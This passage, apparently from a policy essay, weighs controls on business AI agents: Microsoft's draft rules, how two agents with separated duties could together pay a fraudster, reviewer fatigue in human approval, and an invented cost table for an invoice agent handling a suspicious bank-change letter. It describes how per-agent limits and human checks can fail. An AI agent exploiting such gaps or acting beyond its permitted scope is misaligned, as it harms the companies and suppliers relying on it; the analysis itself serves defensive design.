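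One reply is that most customers don't want that much breadth. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* argues that Microsoft's business customers aren't asking for superintelligence and mostly want software that automates complex office work and stays under their control. This is plausible for a company that wants an agent to pay its bills, since it gains nothing if the agent can also renegotiate its leases and would bear the loss if the agent tried. It is less plausible for research laboratories. It also fails where outsiders suffer the harm, because a buyer who doesn't pay for the damage has little reason to spend money on limiting the agent.

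The same regulator also supervised all the mines, so a mine in Western Australia couldn't easily undercut its neighbour by skipping safety controls. A voluntary company code offers no such protection, and Microsoft's draft leaves legal duties unchanged. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, notes that the draft came out while Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower AI development. Companies that ask the whole industry to slow down may not expect to hold back alone for long. Rules that bind every supplier would address that concern much better than promises.

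Limits on each agent may also fail to limit a group of them. Suppose one agent can update supplier records but can't pay anyone, and another can pay suppliers on record but can't edit the records. Neither can send money to a stranger on its own, but together they can if the first enters a false bank account and the second pays into it. Accountants have long handled this risk among employees by separating duties. That works partly because two clerks are unlikely to fall for the same trick or agree to commit the same fraud, but two copies of one model may well make the same mistake.

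Under Microsoft's draft, any agent that receives delegated work must have limits at least as strict as the original agent's and must honour shutdown instructions. Messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default, so the paying agent shouldn't obey an order from the record-keeping agent. But the false account reaches the paying agent as an ordinary entry in a database it has good reason to trust, not as an order. The company therefore has to set limits for the group, for instance by requiring a person to confirm every new bank account, whichever agent entered it. Doing this for every combination of agents quickly gets difficult, since ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950, before counting larger groups.

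All of these safeguards depend on people who may be too busy to check. The testers in Anthropic's study let most of the dangerous commands through, and a company that adds more approvals could easily make its reviewers worse at catching them. It could at least measure the problem by planting harmless but plainly wrong requests among the real ones, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20 in one month and 7 out of 20 in the next, the company has a reason to run fewer agents or hire another reviewer. Two months of small samples wouldn't prove that attention had fallen, but the company would learn more from them than from a written policy requiring human approval.

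### A letter about a bank account

Suppose a company uses an agent to process 10,000 supplier documents a month. The agent matches each invoice to an order and a delivery record, then schedules payment to the account on file. It then receives a letter saying that a supplier has sold its unpaid invoices to a finance company and that all future payments should go to a new account. The designers did not specify how the agent should handle such a letter, which could be genuine or a convincing fake sent by a fraudster.

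The figures below are invented to show how the four responses compare. About 200 documents a month don't fit any type the agent is built to handle. A clerk who costs $45 an hour spends ten minutes on each, so human help costs $1,500 a month.

| Response | What the company does | Monthly cost | Added freedom for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A clerk handles all 200 documents | $1,500 | None |
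| Change the workplace | Suppliers use an online form, which prevents 120 of them | $850 | None |
| Make help cheaper | The agent summarises the evidence, and the clerk needs four minutes | $700 | None |
| Add specific skills | The agent learns a few common types, which cover 100 | $950 | A few actions the designers can list |
| Widen freedom | The agent resolves 190 by any means it finds, including new payments | $175, plus the cost of mistakes | Its own choice of sub-goals and means |

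The costs include the remaining clerk time and a share of the set-up cost, which is spread over three years at $250 a month for the form, $100 for the summaries and $200 for the skills. The agent with wide freedom needs no set-up but uses 50 cents of computing per document.

Wide freedom looks by far the cheapest option before counting losses to fraud, saving $525 a month compared with cheaper help. If a misdirected payment costs $20,000, one about every three years would cancel that saving. That is roughly one in every 7,200 documents the agent resolves. Clerks also fall for fraudulent letters, so the comparison should count only the agent's mistakes beyond those a clerk would have made.

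The agent may well be that reliable, but this company couldn't find out for itself. By the rule of thumb used for the 500 test cases, the agent would have to process about 21,600 documents without an error, and the company would take more than nine years to receive that many. A supplier with 100 such customers could collect them in about five weeks by letting the agent propose answers while clerks made the decisions. So a supplier might eventually have good evidence for giving the agent more freedom. But fraudsters would be studying the agent too, so last year's error rate might not hold.

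The cheaper responses also leave less for an agent to save. With the online form and the summaries together, a clerk handles 80 documents a month and spends four minutes on each. The clerk's time accounts for $240 of the $590 monthly total. Even a perfect agent that cost nothing to run could save only that $240 a month, and one misdirected payment would cancel almost seven years of savings. Adding the skills would raise the total to $670, because they would cost $200 and save $120 of the clerk's time.

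Asking a clerk about the letter costs $3 and a wrong payment costs $20,000, so the agent should ask whenever the chance of fraud is above about one in 6,700. Almost any request to change a bank account is riskier than that, so the company doesn't need a precise estimate. The agent should hold the supplier's invoices, most of which won't be due for weeks, and show the clerk the letter beside the phone number already on file. The clerk calls that number, not the one in the letter, and makes any change to the account personally.

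A company with ten times as many documents should add the skills, because they would save $1,200 of clerk time a month for the same $200. It would have no better reason to let the agent change bank details, since the expected losses would also be ten times as large.
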